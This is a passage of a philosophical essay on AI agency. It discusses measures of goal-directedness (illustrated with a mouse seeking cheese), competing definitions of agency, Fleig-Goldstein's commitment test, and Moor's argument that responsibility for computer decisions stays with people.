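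The approach is attractive for AI because beliefs are hard to find inside a model. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) cites work in which probes that seemed to detect a model's beliefs failed when researchers merely negated the sentences.

Several sets of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour. McGregor and colleagues, whose mathematics is inspired by Dennett, regard this as a strength. For example, a castaway might light a fire every night without being able to tell whether a ship has seen it. We could predict another fire tomorrow by saying that the castaway believes no ship has seen one. We could also predict it by saying that the castaway is unsure, and keeps lighting fires because another one only matters if no ship has seen the earlier ones.

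In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise a measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues that is based on how well we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal.

Suppose a mouse passes through ten junctions, each with two exits, and turns towards some cheese at nine of them. Someone who guesses blindly gives every turn a probability of 50%. Someone who assumes that the mouse heads for the cheese 90% of the time gives the turns it took a geometric average probability of 72%. The difference between 50% and 72% is a sign of how strongly the mouse pursues the cheese.

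If the cheese is removed, no turn is better than any other for getting it, so the assumption no longer helps with prediction, and the mouse scores zero even if it is searching desperately. The measure therefore fails to separate wanting something from being able to get it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that researchers could partly fix this by measuring a system's abilities first.

Their other objections are harder to answer. It is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just food, and whether cream cheese would do. If two mice compete, one that walks away from the cheese might have a poor sense of smell or might be bluffing. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse thinks about the other, and the calculation quickly becomes too large.

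These are good reasons not to expect a single number for how goal-directed a system is, but they don't show that goals exist only in the observer's mind. An experimenter can test what the mouse wants by swapping the cheese for cream cheese, or spoiling it as Adams and Dickinson spoiled their rats' food, and seeing whether the mouse still comes. Some questions about what it wants will have no exact answer. But once an observer has named a goal, how well it predicts behaviour is a matter of fact, just as a train's speed is a matter of fact once we've chosen what to measure it against.

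### Choosing well and answering for the choice

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions of agency with different requirements. Adlam and colleagues compare their definition with a classification by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose simplest agents just react to what they sense. Dai reports that Christian List and Philip Pettit require an agent to represent how things are, have a state that specifies how things should be, and act when the two don't match.

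| Definition of an agent | Thermostat | Expected-time calculator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reacts to what it senses by a fixed rule (Russell and Norvig's simplest kind) | Yes | More than this |
| Represents the world, has a goal and acts to close the gap (List and Pettit) | Arguably | Yes, if it also drives the route |
| Models the world, compares actions and reliably takes the best (Adlam and colleagues) | No | Yes, for two routes |
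| Judges which of its own desires are worth having (Taylor) | No | No |

The third definition requires less than Taylor's and leaves out feeling and consciousness. It covers much of what a chooser needs to handle new situations, but a chooser could meet it fully and still be a poor candidate for praise or blame.

List and Pettit's conditions for holding an agent responsible require more than calculation. The agent must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to judge which is which, and have control over what it does. Dai doubts that AI systems have enough control over many of the harms people worry about. A system that scores job applicants, for example, might represent the whole hiring process as unfair but be able only to output a score.

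Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes conforming to a rule from being committed to it. A driver who speeds by mistake, accepts the criticism and slows down is committed to the speed limit despite having broken it. A car that can't go fast enough to break the limit conforms without any commitment. Fleig-Goldstein proposes that a system is committed to an aim if it can keep pursuing that aim as well as its limits allow, even when those limits change. Suppose a delivery robot loses one of its cameras. A robot committed to safety would slow down or take a quieter road, while one that had only learned safe habits might carry on at its usual speed.

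This test is useful because an engineer can run it, but it most directly measures flexible competence. A robot could slow down for the right reasons and still be unable to understand a complaint from someone it had hit, and many people would think it couldn't be blamed without that understanding. So the test may be better at identifying good choosers than responsible ones.

Moor treats the two questions separately. He would judge how well a computer decides by checking its record or, where there is no clear right answer, its reasons. His example is MYCIN, a medical program that used more than 200 rules and could explain its advice on treating infections. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. Moor also expected that a computer that surpassed people at some kind of decision would very likely decide on a different basis than they do.

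Responsibility, however, stays with people, because Moor is discussing computers that are not persons. He would let them make almost any decision they could make well enough, except a decision to change our basic goals and values. This exception is close to the questions Taylor cares about, but Moor makes it because we want computers to work for our ends, whether or not they could evaluate those ends.

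Keeping the questions apart also makes it harder for people to blame a machine for their own decisions. In one of Moor's examples, a company announces that a computer has decided to lay off 20% of the staff. In fact, the managers chose to lay people off, and the computer only worked out, perhaps perfectly, which 20% had been there for the shortest time.
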